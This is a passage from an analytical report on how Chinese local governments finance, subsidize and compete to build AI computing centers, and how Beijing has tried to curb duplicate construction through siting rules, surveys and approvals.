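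A center can raise local GDP while losing money, because GDP is measured before depreciation, the yearly loss in value of buildings and machines. For example, a center might earn 100 million yuan a year, spend 60 million on electricity and other purchases and 10 million on wages, and record 80 million in depreciation. Its owner would lose 50 million yuan a year, but the center would add 40 million to GDP, which is its revenue minus its purchases.

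### Building before there are customers

A city that paid for a computing center out of its ordinary budget would probably want customers before building it, but several kinds of finance let cities build without them.

The most formal source of funding is the special bond, which a province issues for itself or for its cities and counties. Beijing limits how much each province may issue, and the project is supposed to earn enough to repay the debt. At the end of 2024, the State Council added computing equipment to the list of projects that can use special bonds as their own capital, which banks want to see before they lend. A local government can therefore use a forecast of future rent to justify a bond, then use the bond money as the capital needed to get a bank loan.

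A bond-financed computing project in Jinan, the capital of Shandong, shows the weakness of those forecasts. The Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, reported in July 2026 that the project was expected to pay for itself in 10.5 years. The hardware lasts about five years. If the project's yearly income stayed constant, it would have recovered 48 percent of its cost by the time the machines needed replacing. If that income instead fell by 10 percent a year, the project would never recover its full cost, however long the machines kept running. Buildings and power lines last longer than five years, which makes the forecast more plausible, but most of the money in an AI center usually goes on chips and servers.

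It is more realistic to assume that a computing center's income will shrink. *囤卡三年* (偏科声, 2026) reports that one operator's monthly rent for low-end equipment fell from 30,000 yuan to under 6,000. According to the article, intelligent computing centers usually take five to eight years to pay back their investment, while new chips arrive about every year. It also estimates that governments and their investment companies make up about 35 percent of investors.

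Those investment companies are the second source of money. Cities set them up to build roads and housing, and many now need a new line of business. *算力风暴* (文 and 王, 2025) describes one, owned by Shenzhen's Longgang district, that planned to spend 2.2 billion yuan on 10 EFLOPS in three phases. 文 and 王, who work for the credit-rating agency Dagong, praise such projects for matching local demand. Yet they list the ways the company intends to sell computing power without giving any sales figures.

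Provincial companies can borrow far more. Shandong's state railway investor has over 570 billion yuan of assets and plenty of bank credit, but railways pay back slowly. In 2024 it entered computing, where customers pay monthly or quarterly. *从铁路基建“跨界”* (大众新闻, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had invested more than 10 billion yuan and owned over 30 EFLOPS. The article also puts electricity at about 75 percent of the cost of computing power. That can only be true if the figure leaves out the chips, because 10 billion yuan of equipment spread over five years costs 2 billion a year.

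Contractors can also carry part of the cost by building first and waiting for payment. National rules from 2019 forbid this in government investment projects, but a city can assign the project to a local company and argue that it is a commercial venture. Other cities use industry funds. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi, set up a 2 billion yuan fund and has paid out 1.085 billion, mainly for power and computing infrastructure, according to 张 and 徐 (2026).

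| Project | Announced cost | Announced size |
|---|---|---|
| Shatian, Dongguan | 100 billion yuan | An island park, due by 2030 |
| Shandong's railway investor | Over 10 billion yuan so far | Over 30 EFLOPS, mostly in other provinces |
| Qingyang, Gansu | 5.1 billion yuan | Designed for 100,000 chips |
| Jiashan, Zhejiang | 5 billion yuan | 15 EFLOPS open, 30 planned |
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 2.2 billion yuan | 10 EFLOPS planned |

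The costs in the table probably do not cover the same things. In Qingyang, a city in one of the eight national hubs, builders started the 5.1-billion-yuan center in July 2026, according to 赛格大道. The budget works out to 51,000 yuan for each of 100,000 chips, including the building. That is less than many modern AI chips cost, so the money presumably pays for the building, power and cooling, while tenants supply the machines. Qingyang would then have a large center but perhaps no computing power to count toward a quota.

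Jinan's plans similarly exceed its present capacity. Its city investment company is designing a network to the standard of a 100,000-chip cluster. A cluster of that size would provide about 34 EFLOPS if it used chips like those in China Mobile's Hohhot center. Jinan had just over 8.6 EFLOPS of AI capacity in September, according to *算力破1万P、数字生态全国第7！济南从“数字”向“数智”全面跃升* (董, 2026).

### Who takes the losses

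Local state companies often take on these projects. The head of one such company told Liaowang that attracting firms for the government was among its computing center's most important tasks. The government wanted to offer compute below the market price and private operators refused, so the state company had to provide it. The subsidy went to the center's users, not the company. Its income covered running costs but not depreciation.

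In effect, the city had paid to attract investment without putting the cost in its budget. This is convenient until the machines need replacing. City leaders often move on after three or four years, so someone else may be in charge by then. A payback period of 10.5 years could easily be longer than three leaders' terms combined.

It also means that a city may want to keep a center that loses money. If Beijing offered to take the quota and compensate the company for lost rent, the company might be delighted, but the city would still lose the cheap compute it was using to attract firms.

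### Ulanqab

Ulanqab, an Inner Mongolian city that takes much of Beijing's overflow computing demand, has gone further than any other city in this competition. By mid-November 2026 it had signed 109 projects with over 25 gigawatts of planned computing load, according to Xinhua's *风光蓄势 绿算潮起* (2026). That is slightly more than all the data-center capacity SemiAnalysis found in China. Ulanqab's running capacity was 220 EFLOPS, up 85 percent in a year. The mayor hopes to pass 1,000 EFLOPS by 2030, which alone would use up a national quota of 1,000 EFLOPS.

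The projects signed in Ulanqab are worth over 500 billion yuan, about four times the city's yearly GDP of 126 billion, according to *二十年前的大危机，让这个北方小城拿到了AI时代的大结果* (星海情报局, 2026). The article traces the city's advantage to a 2002 power industry reform, which left western Inner Mongolia with a separate grid and more electricity than it could send elsewhere. Data centers there pay 0.33 to 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about half the price in Beijing.

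For Inner Mongolia, computing is a way to earn more from its wind and solar power. According to *内蒙古乌兰察布* (科技日报, 2026), the region's chairman, Bao Gang, compared selling electricity to selling wheat, selling computing power to selling flour, and the next step, selling the output of AI models, to selling bread. With the boom, the number of restaurants in a village near the data centers has grown from 4 before 2023 to 35 now.

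It is harder to say how much of the money stays local. Ulanqab's computing industry had revenue of 3.66 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 and used 3.27 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. 星海情报局 estimates that the city keeps only 10 to 15 percent of the value, as payments for power, land and construction. But at local prices, the electricity alone would have cost about 1.1 billion yuan, or 30 percent of that revenue. The 10 to 15 percent estimate only makes sense as a share of the whole supply chain, including chips and servers made elsewhere.

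Xinhua counts more than 15,000 people working directly for Ulanqab's data centers. Liu Ziyu, who studies data centers and regional government at Guizhou University, told 时代周报 (2026), in *对话刘子瑜*, that even a very large data center may need only a few dozen people on site once it is running. Both figures can be right if most of the 15,000 are construction workers, whose jobs will end when construction does. Liu compares a data center to a hydroelectric dam, which needs thousands of builders and then a small crew, and doubts that Ulanqab needs to build a city around it. Liu also warns of "digital extractivism", in which companies use a place's land and energy while research and profits stay elsewhere.

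These benefits are modest for a project list of this size, but Ulanqab has few other ways to get them. Shanghai would lose less by giving up a data center because it would still have the companies that use it.

### An admission ticket

Officials told the Economic Observer that cities also build early because having capacity would let them join a future national dispatch system. The system would send computing jobs to whichever center had room, much as a grid operator calls on power stations, so a city with machines could receive work from elsewhere. A city that waited might find that Beijing no longer allowed new centers.

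A city that expects to share its machines through a national system may see no reason to wait for local customers. There is some evidence that pooling can fill idle machines. CCTV, citing the operators of a network linking more than 30 computing centers, reported that the network's use rose from under half of capacity to full. But these are mostly scientific computing centers, and they began with many research users. A city with old chips and a slow connection could join a national system and still get no jobs, because the system would have better places to send them.

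Shaanxi was not among the eight national hubs, but it built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one, according to ASPI Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. A compute quota would give provinces much more to gain from building speculatively. If officials expected shares to follow existing capacity, they would have a strong reason to install machines before the treaty's reference date, even if nobody wanted to rent them.

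### Selling across provincial lines

A national market would let Gansu or Inner Mongolia rent computing power to coastal firms without persuading those firms to move. But the province that has the machines and the province that uses them would still have three questions to settle.

The tax dispute follows from the registration rules. Shandong's railway investor put most of its machines in the national hubs, where power is cheaper, but in November 2026 it set up a company in Jinan to sell and schedule computing power. If that company signs the contracts and a branch or supplier in Gansu owns the machines, the two can set the price the Jinan company pays to use them. A low price leaves more of the profit in Shandong. Tax authorities can challenge prices between related companies, but they would need to agree on the value of an hour's use of a particular chip, and rental prices have been falling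 fast.

GDP is similarly hard to assign to a province. China's statisticians generally count output where a business unit is based, so the output of a center without separate accounts may be included in its parent company's figures elsewhere. Gansu could then supply the land and electricity while another province reported the growth. The province that uses the compute also has some claim to the output, because its AI companies turn the calculations into products. Counting the rent in the host province and the products in the other would be sensible and avoid double counting, but the host would get the smaller figure.

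Chinese provinces also have to meet energy targets, and data centers use a lot of power for each yuan they earn. By October 2026, Ulanqab was providing Beijing with 75 EFLOPS of computing power, about two-fifths of its running capacity at the time, according to 内蒙古新闻网. If the same fraction of Ulanqab's electricity had served Beijing in the first half of the year, it would have come to about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours. Inner Mongolia could reasonably object to having that electricity counted against its own target, although Beijing could respond that Inner Mongolia invited the data centers in.

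Until provinces settle these questions, a coastal city that wants the tax, the GDP and the companies is better off building its own center, even if electricity there costs twice as much. This is a major reason for duplicate construction. Dividing compute quotas by province would add a fourth dispute, over which province's quota a rented chip counts against.

### Was the competition worth it?

The argument for competition is that it produced a lot of computing power quickly. Inner Mongolia's total capacity grew from 94 EFLOPS at the end of 2024 to 237 a year later and 363 in August 2026. Demand also rose, with Chinese AI services handling about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026. A planner who had approved only the centers with customers in 2024 would have approved too few to meet this demand.

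Liu's history of Ulanqab partly supports this. The city began attracting data centers around 2013, mainly for storage and backup. The central government launched East Data, West Computing in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, when planners were still thinking about cloud storage. The land, power supply and fiber to Beijing were ready when AI companies suddenly needed them.

Prepared sites keep their value, unlike chips bought in 2023. A city that bought those chips early earned little from renting them out for several years and now owns old equipment. The defense of building early is therefore much stronger for a city that prepared sites than for one that borrowed to fill them with chips.

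Guizhou's results are harder to judge. The province started early and offered large subsidies but still makes no profit on its data centers, according to ASPI Strategist. The publication also cites Guizhou's rank of 22nd in GDP, which proves little because the province was one of China's poorest long before it had data centers. In Gui'an, the new district where many of the centers stand, Liu found that farmers had gained construction jobs near home, and that the roads and schools remained after some of the companies had left. But some engineers hired by the district at high salaries left within a year.

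Competition among local governments explains only part of the construction. Telecom carriers accounted for more than half of the large data-center tenders in the first seven months of 2026, as Wu reports, and private firms have invested over 200 billion yuan in Inner Mongolia's computing industry. With cheap power and soaring demand, these companies would surely have built a good deal without that competition. But they needed local officials to provide land, permits and grid connections, and competition probably made officials much quicker to do so.

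## How do local governments already steer computing power to local firms?

Many Chinese cities and provinces pay part of the bill when a local firm rents computing power, usually through a subsidy called a compute voucher. In Shenzhen, the firm hands the voucher to the computing center as partial payment. In Jiangxi and some other places, the firm pays the whole bill, then claims part of the money back from the government. Local governments introduced vouchers in 2023, according to ASPI Strategist, and were still announcing new schemes in November 2026. The officials who run these schemes decide which firms qualify, which centers may serve them and how much help each firm can get. A province dividing a compute quota would face much the same decisions, although a voucher doesn't entitle a firm to a fixed amount of compute, and a firm without one can still rent at full price.

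### How a voucher works in Shenzhen

Shenzhen, the technology city next to Hong Kong, publishes detailed rules for its voucher, which pays for training AI models and for testing them during training.

A computing provider must join Shenzhen's register before it can accept the city's vouchers. 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025), a guide from the city's science and technology bureau, lists the conditions. A provider needs a company or branch in Shenzhen, a telecom license from MIIT, a system that logs customers' use, and at least 300 PFLOPS of AI capacity, or roughly 300 H100s. It must be equipped to serve customers in Shenzhen, but the conditions don't require its machines to be there. A company with chips in Inner Mongolia could apparently qualify by opening a Shenzhen branch.

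The rules for users are stricter about location. 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025) requires the applicant to be a company, university or research institute that operates in Shenzhen and is a separate legal entity. A Beijing company would need a Shenzhen subsidiary, since a branch does not qualify as a separate legal entity. Applicants must spend at least 500,000 yuan a year on rented AI compute and prove that the project leader and two main colleagues work full-time in the city. The voucher covers up to 50 percent of the contract, or 60 percent for a company less than a year old. No user can claim more than 10 million yuan a year.

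Suppose a Shenzhen company signs a contract for 8 million yuan of computing power and the city approves a voucher for 4 million. The company pays the other 4 million and trains its model. The provider then claims the voucher's value from the city by submitting invoices, records of the company's bank transfers and evidence of the training results. The city rejects claims if the provider and the user have an ownership link or similar tie, according to 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026). Without this rule, two related companies could agree on an inflated price and share the subsidy.

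### The subsidy race

Shenzhen has sharply raised the yearly limit on its training-compute vouchers. In 2024 the limit was 3 million yuan for small and medium-sized firms and 2 million for larger ones, according to 深圳市科技创新局's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024). In 2025 it was 10 million yuan for everyone.

The magazine Liaowang, whose investigation Xinhua republished in May 2026, found large differences in subsidies between cities. One southern city capped them at 10 million yuan per user per year, while a provincial capital in the northeast capped them at 1 million. The magazine did not name the southern city, but the terms match Shenzhen's. Some leading cities in the Yangtze Delta paid up to 50 percent of the bill, and in some places firms could combine subsidies from different levels of government. If a city paid 50 percent and one of its districts added 20 percent, the firm would pay the remaining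 30 percent.

Other governments' published rules show a similar spread. The table's last column shows the most an established firm could get if it spent 20 million yuan on eligible computing power in a year.

| Place | Largest share paid | Yearly ceiling per user | Subsidy on a 20-million-yuan bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 50% | 10 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Zhuhai (2025 draft) | 50% | 10 million yuan | 10 million yuan |
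| Beijing's development zone | 30% | 20 million yuan | 6 million yuan |
| Liaoning | 30% | 2 million yuan | 2 million yuan |
| Jiangxi | 20% | 1 million yuan | 1 million yuan |

The Beijing zone is better for a firm with a computing bill above about 33 million yuan, because its maximum subsidy is twice Shenzhen's. But the zone budgets 100 million yuan a year for vouchers, according to 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026), so five firms receiving the maximum could use it all up. Jiangxi's voucher rules, which took effect in August 2026, let the province reduce the percentage it pays if claims exceed its budget, so a firm there cannot be sure of its subsidy when it signs a contract.

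Some governments have tried to limit the subsidy race. Liaoning lets firms combine its voucher with city and county subsidies but caps the total at 30 percent of the bill, Yicai reported in October 2026. Shenzhen rejects a project if other public grants already cover more than half of the contract.

These sums are small relative to the whole industry. Hangzhou raised its yearly total to 250 million yuan in a 2024 AI industry policy, while Hohhot sets aside 50 million a year, according to 廉 (2026). Even the 500 million yuan that Zhuhai proposed is less than 0.1 percent of what China invested in intelligent computing infrastructure in the first three quarters of 2026. A voucher can halve a start-up's largest expense, but it would hardly affect how much compute ByteDance uses.

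It is unclear how often vouchers persuade a firm to move. A software company in Jiangsu told Liaowang that it had set up a joint venture in Shanghai because the city offered subsidies and found it a partner with computing power. But a chip-design software company that moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai said it had gone for the local industry and the chance to try out its products. Its deputy general manager said companies needed these opportunities more than help with compute. According to Liaowang, an official in an eastern city also warned that some AI companies had taken subsidies and then failed or disappeared, leaving few assets for the government to recover.

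The newest schemes also subsidize tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of a finished model. In November 2026, Chongqing announced compute vouchers of up to 10 million yuan per firm a year and token vouchers of up to 1 million yuan (华龙网, *买算力最高补贴1000万元 重庆出台20条措施支持词元驱动数据产业*, 2026). Jiangxi's second round of vouchers in 2026 also covers up to 10 percent of the cost of tokens and data sets (邵, *最高150万元！江西第二批算力券开始兑现*, 2026). National Business Daily reported that Hubei announced in September that it would extend its vouchers to models and tokens and pay a larger share of the cost.

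A firm that buys tokens may not know which province the model runs in. Token vouchers therefore help local firms but may not send business to local computing centers unless the government also controls where firms can spend them.

### Platforms, reservations and data rules

Some local governments restrict where firms can buy subsidized computing power. Under Zhuhai's draft measures, a firm would get the compute subsidy only if it bought through the city's online platform. Liaoning requires providers to register on a provincial platform and says it wants its vouchers to help computing centers inside the province expand, according to China News Service (2026). Jiangxi asks providers to have "localized" service capacity, which officials could read as either a local support team or local machines.

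Shanghai has a platform that matches suppliers of computing power with users and schedules the work. A 2026 notice from the city's data bureau and telecom regulator invited suppliers to connect their machines, report the machines' type and capacity, and serve customers in the city. Both suppliers and users had to be organizations established in Shanghai. Joining was voluntary, but the more firms join, the more the city learns about who uses its computing power, which officials would need to know to manage a quota.

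In Hunan, local officials help decide which firms receive computing subsidies. A firm must first register on the provincial computing platform, which requires approval from its city's industry bureau and then from the province. After the firm applies for the subsidy, the local industry and finance offices review the application and decide whether to recommend it, according to 赵 (2026), in *别错过！算力券补贴申报11月16日截止*. These officials could favor firms they know, but they can also visit applicants to check them.

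A local government can also reserve capacity. One computing park keeps 15 percent of its capacity for small local firms. A reservation affects outsiders more directly than a voucher does, because they cannot rent the reserved machines even if they offer a higher price. Reserving capacity is close to what a province would do under a quota. But the reserved machines may sit idle if local firms don't want them, while customers elsewhere are short of compute.

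Data rules can also steer work to local computing centers without mentioning computing power. If a hospital, government office or state company has to keep its records within the province, it can only use computing centers there, even if electricity is cheaper in Inner Mongolia. These rules may be meant to protect security or privacy rather than local centers, but they still give those centers customers that outsiders can't compete for.

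### Chongqing's computing base in Xinjiang

Chongqing, a municipality with the same rank as a province, has chosen to get part of its computing power from Xinjiang, where it already sends data for model training. A plan its government issued in June 2026 would expand this into a "Chongqing (Xinjiang) computing base" with clusters on the scale of 10,000 chips. Companies would take part on market terms, and the two regions would build two separate fiber routes between them so that a break in one would not cut off access to the machines.

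The arrangement suits both sides. Xinjiang has plenty of wind and solar power but few local AI customers, so it gains investment without losing computing power that its own firms would have used. Chongqing gets cheaper computing for its car makers and other industries, and wants the number of local companies using computing power to rise from 2,000 in 2025 to 10,000 in 2027.

The Xinjiang project alone could not meet Chongqing's target for AI capacity. The city aims for 100 EFLOPS in 2027, up from 30 in 2025 and a planned 50 in 2026. With chips like those in China Mobile's Hohhot center, a 10,000-chip cluster would provide about 3.4 EFLOPS, or 7 percent of the increase planned for 2027. To reach its target, Chongqing would need many such clusters or much faster chips.

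The target covers "dispatchable" capacity, meaning machines that Chongqing can send work to, and probably includes some machines in Xinjiang. If those machines counted against Xinjiang's share of a quota, the two governments might find it harder to cooperate, because Xinjiang would be giving up part of a fixed allowance as well as selling electricity.

### Measuring local protectionism

Economists use the term "local protectionism" for policies that favor a region's own firms over competitors from elsewhere in the country. In a simple case from 2021, the city of Huanggang, in Hubei, required agencies that wanted to manage its tenders to have fixed premises in the city. It later canceled the resulting list of approved agencies, according to 国家发展改革委's *违背市场准入负面清单典型案例及处理情况通报（第3期）*, an NDRC list of violations. Shenzhen began restricting outside haulers of sand and construction waste in 2012,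 and its system of special permits was still operating in early 2021, according to 国家发展改革委's *违背市场准入负面清单典型案例及处理情况通报（第1期）*.

The economic harm from such policies is hard to measure because people may prefer local products anyway. *Local Protectionism, Market Structure, and Social Welfare* (Barwick, Cao and Li, 2021) addressed this problem using registration records for new cars in China from 2009 to 2011. It found that state-owned car makers and joint ventures with foreign companies had much higher market shares in their home provinces than nationally.

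Barwick and colleagues then compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of provincial borders. Buyers in these counties tend to have similar incomes, roads and access to dealers. If a brand's market share changes sharply at the border, provincial policy is a more likely cause than local taste or distance from the factory. They also surveyed consumers and ran other tests, and concluded that subsidies and similar policies for local brands were the main cause of the difference.

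Finally, they modeled how consumers choose cars and how companies set prices to estimate what would happen without the protection. They found that the protection had cost consumers 21.9 billion yuan by pushing them toward cars they would not otherwise have chosen. This was 41 percent of the subsidy, so the total subsidy was about 53 billion yuan. The provinces were in a prisoner's dilemma because together they would have been better off without protection, but no province would have gained by giving it up alone.

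Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for compute vouchers, and the car results don't transfer directly. The car subsidies favored local producers, whereas compute vouchers mainly favor local users, who can often choose among several providers. The waste may come less from firms renting the wrong machines than from their opening offices in the wrong city. But local governments face a similar dilemma, because a city that ends its vouchers risks losing firms to neighbors that keep theirs. Ending this competition would therefore take a higher authority.

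### The fair-competition rules

Beijing has tried to restrict this kind of favoritism across the economy. In 2022 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for a "unified national market", in which goods, workers, capital and data could move between regions without local barriers. The State Council's Fair Competition ReviewRegulations, which took effect in August 2024, require officials to check any policy that affects businesses before issuing it, and prohibit 19 kinds of provision, according to 赵, in *《公平竞争审查条例》将于8月施行 为保障公平竞争作出制度安排*. For example, a local government may not keep out goods from elsewhere or stop a local firm from leaving.

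The national market regulator's implementing measures, in force since April 2025, come closer to covering vouchers, though they don't mention them. A local government may not make a subsidy depend on an outside firm moving its registration to the area or paying tax there, unless national law or the State Council allows it. This seems to rule out paying a company to relocate. But a city can argue that its voucher is open to every firm already operating there and doesn't require anyone to move. The ban covers subsidies for "specific" businesses, a term that excludes businesses identified by fair, objective and non-exclusive conditions.

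Conditions on computing providers look harder to defend. The measures forbid subsidies that discriminate against goods and services from elsewhere, and they bar officials from using rewards or unreasonable lists of approved suppliers to steer customers toward particular firms. A provider without a Shenzhen branch could complain that the city's register does this. Shenzhen could reply that any qualified provider can open a branch, and that providers without one can still sell without vouchers.

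Even a policy that fails the review can go ahead if it promotes scientific progress or the country's capacity for innovation. The government must show that no less harmful alternative would work and set a reasonable end date. A city could easily argue that AI vouchers promote innovation, but it would have more trouble showing that they had to exclude firms from other cities.

The review also depends heavily on the governments it is meant to restrain. When a city government issues a policy, its own market regulator reviews the policy with the department that drafted it. When a department issues a policy by itself, it also does the review. Anyone can complain to a market regulator, and a higher-level regulator can take over the case, summon the officials responsible or recommend disciplinary action. But a firm that relies on a city for land, permits or subsidies may not want to complain.

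Some evidence suggests that such reviews can change how governments spend money. Yan and Li (2023) studied an earlier version of the system and found that the gap in subsidies between state-owned and private companies narrowed significantly after governments adopted it. But they compared firms by type of owner, and a city could treat its own state-owned and private firms equally while still excluding firms from elsewhere.

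The rules have not stopped local governments from offering vouchers. Jiangxi, Liaoning and Chongqing all issued new voucher rules or announced new schemes in the second half of 2026. Shanghai promised in August to subsidize computing power "in accordance with laws and regulations", Yicai reported, but the same plan called for wider use of vouchers. In September the national market regulator published seven cases of local governments restricting competition, its second batch since July. MLex's *China names seven local competition-restriction cases involving market access* (2026) lists the sectors involved, which include pharmaceuticals, coal sales, funeral services and internet cafés but not computing. Industry officials in several Yangtze Delta cities told Liaowang that they wanted guidance on voucher rules and on whether the schemes were needed.

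## What has Beijing done to stop duplicate construction, and has it worked?

Beijing has set rules on where cities may put large data centers, how full existing centers must be before cities plan more, and which projects local governments may join, but it has not limited how much computing power each province may have. The rules have become stricter since mid-2024, yet China's AI capacity more than tripled between June 2025 and September 2026.

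### The half-full rule

When Beijing launched East Data, West Computing in 2022, it showed builders where it wanted data centers but left them largely free to build elsewhere. In July 2024 the NDRC, MIIT, the National Energy Administration and the National Data Administration tried to give the program more force with a *Special Action Plan for the Green and Low-Carbon Development of Data Centers*. They asked builders to prioritize the hubs' designated clusters for new large data centers. They also said that cities with a rack-up rate below 50 percent should "in principle" not plan new clusters or large centers.

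The 50 percent test covers all the data centers in a city that have been running for more than a year. If a city has 10,000 racks in such centers and equipment in 4,500 of them, its rate is 45 percent and it should stop planning new data centers. Once it fills another 500 racks, it may start again. Old servers count as much as new ones, even if they are idle. A center less than a year old doesn't count, so a city could open a large, empty one in spring and still pass the test in autumn.

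The rule also leaves room for fairly big AI projects. Chinese planners have traditionally called a data center "large" if it has at least 3,000 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, or 7.5 megawatts. That much power can run roughly 5,000 H100s and their servers, which provide about 5 EFLOPS. A city that had failed the test could therefore build a center just below that threshold with more than half the AI capacity that all of Jinan reported in September 2026.

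The four agencies also wanted the hub regions to receive at least 60 percent of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025. The plan does not divide that share among individual hubs, such as Guizhou and the Yangtze Delta.

The agencies' main power over builders came from energy rules. A large project has to pass an energy review before construction starts, and the plan made these reviews stricter. It also encouraged local governments to make builders offset a new center's energy use by closing inefficient old ones. A city that applied this strictly would cap its data centers' energy use, but it could still add computing power because newer chips do more calculations per kilowatt-hour.

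By contrast, the agencies told local officials to speed up energy reviews for AI centers in Beijing's own national layout and to make sure these centers had enough power.

The agencies also tried to weaken the reasons for duplicate building. Local governments were to withdraw their special electricity discounts for energy-hungry industries. Eastern and western regions were to pair up to create "computing enclaves", so that an eastern region could use capacity in the west instead of building its own. The agencies promised a better way for the two sides to share the benefits but gave no formula.

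### The survey of 2025

In spring 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered a national survey of computing power. For the survey, a notice from Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (2025) required companies to report every general-purpose or AI computing facility in the city that they had built, were building or planned to build as of midnight on March 31. The form covered investment, rack-up rates, the number of chips and the share of them made in China. The notice was dated April 17, and companies had until April 22 to submit stamped paper copies and a USB stick.

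This was close to the inventory that a compute quota would require, and Beijing relied on local departments to collect it. Shanghai warned companies that they were mainly responsible for the figures and normally could not change them later. But a company with an empty center had reason to make its figures look better, and five days left little time to count carefully.

Reuters, citing two unnamed sources and a document, reported in July 2025 that projects planned after March 20 faced closer scrutiny and that the NDRC had banned local governments from taking part in small computing projects. Another source said the NDRC would set thresholds for new projects, including an agreement to buy the project's computing power and a minimum utilization rate, but did not say how high they were. An unbuilt center has no utilization rate, so that test presumably applies to a forecast or to existing centers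 nearby.

A purchase agreement is a better test of demand than a count of full racks because a customer has to commit money. But a city can ask one of its own companies to sign, and the requirement changes little if the buyers are government bodies and state-owned firms. A project manager at a server supplier told Reuters that investors and local governments already tended to build without regard to market demand because they expected such buyers to purchase the computing power.

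The ban on small projects partly closed the gap below the 3,000-rack line for local governments, but a private company could apparently still build a small center with its own money.

Some small centers are worth having. A center with a few hundred PFLOPS is enough to train a small model, adapt an existing one or run one for local users, according to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report on AI computing centers by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under MIIT. The academy also found that centers led by local governments or state-owned investors were delivering less than they should. A municipal center of any size may therefore be a poor investment because its owner can't find or serve customers.

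### Xi's question

At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Chinese officials take such remarks from the top leader very seriously. But a rhetorical question doesn't specify which projects to cancel, and most governors can argue that their own province should continue.

The NDRC repeated the warning in late August. Zhang Kailin, the deputy head of its high-tech department, promised to avoid "disorderly competition" and follow-the-crowd investment, and said provinces should build on their own strengths, according to Fortune. Zhang did not say which part of the AI industry had too much investment. Nurmamat reported in *China doubles down on AI* that the NDRC said at the same news conference that it would keep issuing vouchers for computing power. That week, the State Council had published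 a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. A mayor could reasonably conclude that Beijing wanted more computing power and that its warning applied only to wasteful projects in other cities.

By November the NDRC was taking a firmer line on location than the 2024 plan, which had only given the hub clusters priority. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said that under the next stage of policy new large computing facilities would in principle have to go into those clusters, and that small, scattered and inefficient ones would merge or close faster, according to the energy newspaper 中国能源报 (2025). "In principle" still allows exceptions, and provinces will request them for projects they favor.

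### Restraint and expansion in 2026

In April 2026 the Politburo listed computing as one of six national infrastructure networks, along with water, power, telecoms, urban pipelines and logistics. This raised its national priority and promised it large investment. Guo Mingjun, who works on the economics of computing at an NDRC institute, estimated that new direct investment in the computing network would total 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, according to People's Daily.

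Other central plans were similarly expansive. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Beijing was preparing a five-year program worth about 2 trillion yuan for a national network of AI data centers, with 80 percent Chinese technology. The Bank of China and its partners plan to provide at least 300 billion yuan of financing for the computing industry by 2030 and to support at least 100 major AI computing centers, according to 经济参考报 (2026), a Xinhua newspaper. These figures probably overlap, but they are all much larger than what local governments spend on vouchers, so a province could hardly read them as a signal to stop building.

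Beijing made two announcements on June 18, 2026, and neither restricted construction. In the first, MIIT and six other departments issued a plan for 2026 to 2028 to get large, medium-sized and small companies in the platform economy to work together, according to Xinhua's *China unveils action plan on coordinated development of platform enterprises* (2026). *MIIT and Six Other Departments Release the Action Plan*, a summary by the American technology trade group USITO, includes computing power among the plan's many topics, but as a service for companies to share and sell.

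According to China Daily, the NDRC said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the computing network, while the government coordinated and offered guidance. The Party has used the phrase "decisive role" about markets since 2013, so it may not indicate a new policy. If the NDRC meant it literally, companies would choose which provinces got the computing centers, and planners would mostly connect the centers.

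Beijing added some controls in the second half of the year. In July the NDRC and the National Energy Administration required builders to plan new data centers together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). The requirement favors the windy and sunny west, although a coastal province with offshore wind could also comply.

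By September, large projects needed national approval before construction, according to China Money Network's *China's Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026). The article doesn't define a large project or name the approving agency. If Beijing applies this requirement consistently, it is the strongest of these measures, because a city can no longer exempt its own project. But case-by-case approval doesn't set a total for any province. Beijing could approve ten centers in one province and none in its neighbor, then ten more the next year.

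The State Council discussed the computing network on September 11. According to Xinhua, it called for a sensible layout and orderly construction, and also for a bigger role for the market. Zhu Keli, who heads a private economic research institute, told CCTV.com that orderly construction required better rules on which projects may enter the industry, and better energy reviews and monitoring. Zhu evidently thought the approval system still needed work two years after the half-full rule.

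In November, MIIT, the NDRC and the Party's cyberspace office called for a network with three levels, "hub, region and edge", Yicai reported. The hubs would hold the big clusters, regional centers would serve users in their part of the country, and small edge sites would handle tasks that need an instant response. This division is sensible, but it also gives provinces outside the eight hubs an official category for new centers.

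### Connecting what already exists

Beijing has also tried to make duplicate centers less necessary. If a factory in Hubei can easily rent idle chips in Gansu, its city has a weaker case for buying more. MIIT's *Action Plan for Computing Power Interconnection* (2025) aims to connect most of the country's public computing power through common standards by 2028.

In mid-2025 this looked difficult. Reuters reported that many western centers could not send data to users within 20 milliseconds, the government's limit for 2025. The centers also used a mix of Nvidia, Huawei and other chips, and software written for one often needs changes to run on another. Delay now seems to be less of a problem. The state news site 中国网 (2026) reported the NDRC as saying that the delay between any province and the eight hubs had fallen below 20 milliseconds by the end of 2025. That figure describes the trunk network,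 so a center with a poor local connection could still be slower.

Distance has therefore become a weak justification for building a local center to train models, and a doubtful one for most everyday uses of AI. Incompatible chips remain a better justification, as do disputes over tax and economic output, which faster fiber does not settle.

### No province has a ceiling

None of these central documents sets a cap or target for the computing power of an individual province or hub. The closest they come is the 60 percent goal for the hub regions as a group. Hubs must also meet targets for utilization and clean electricity, according to China Money Network, but a hub of any size can meet those. MIIT's yearly targets for 2023 to 2025 were national.

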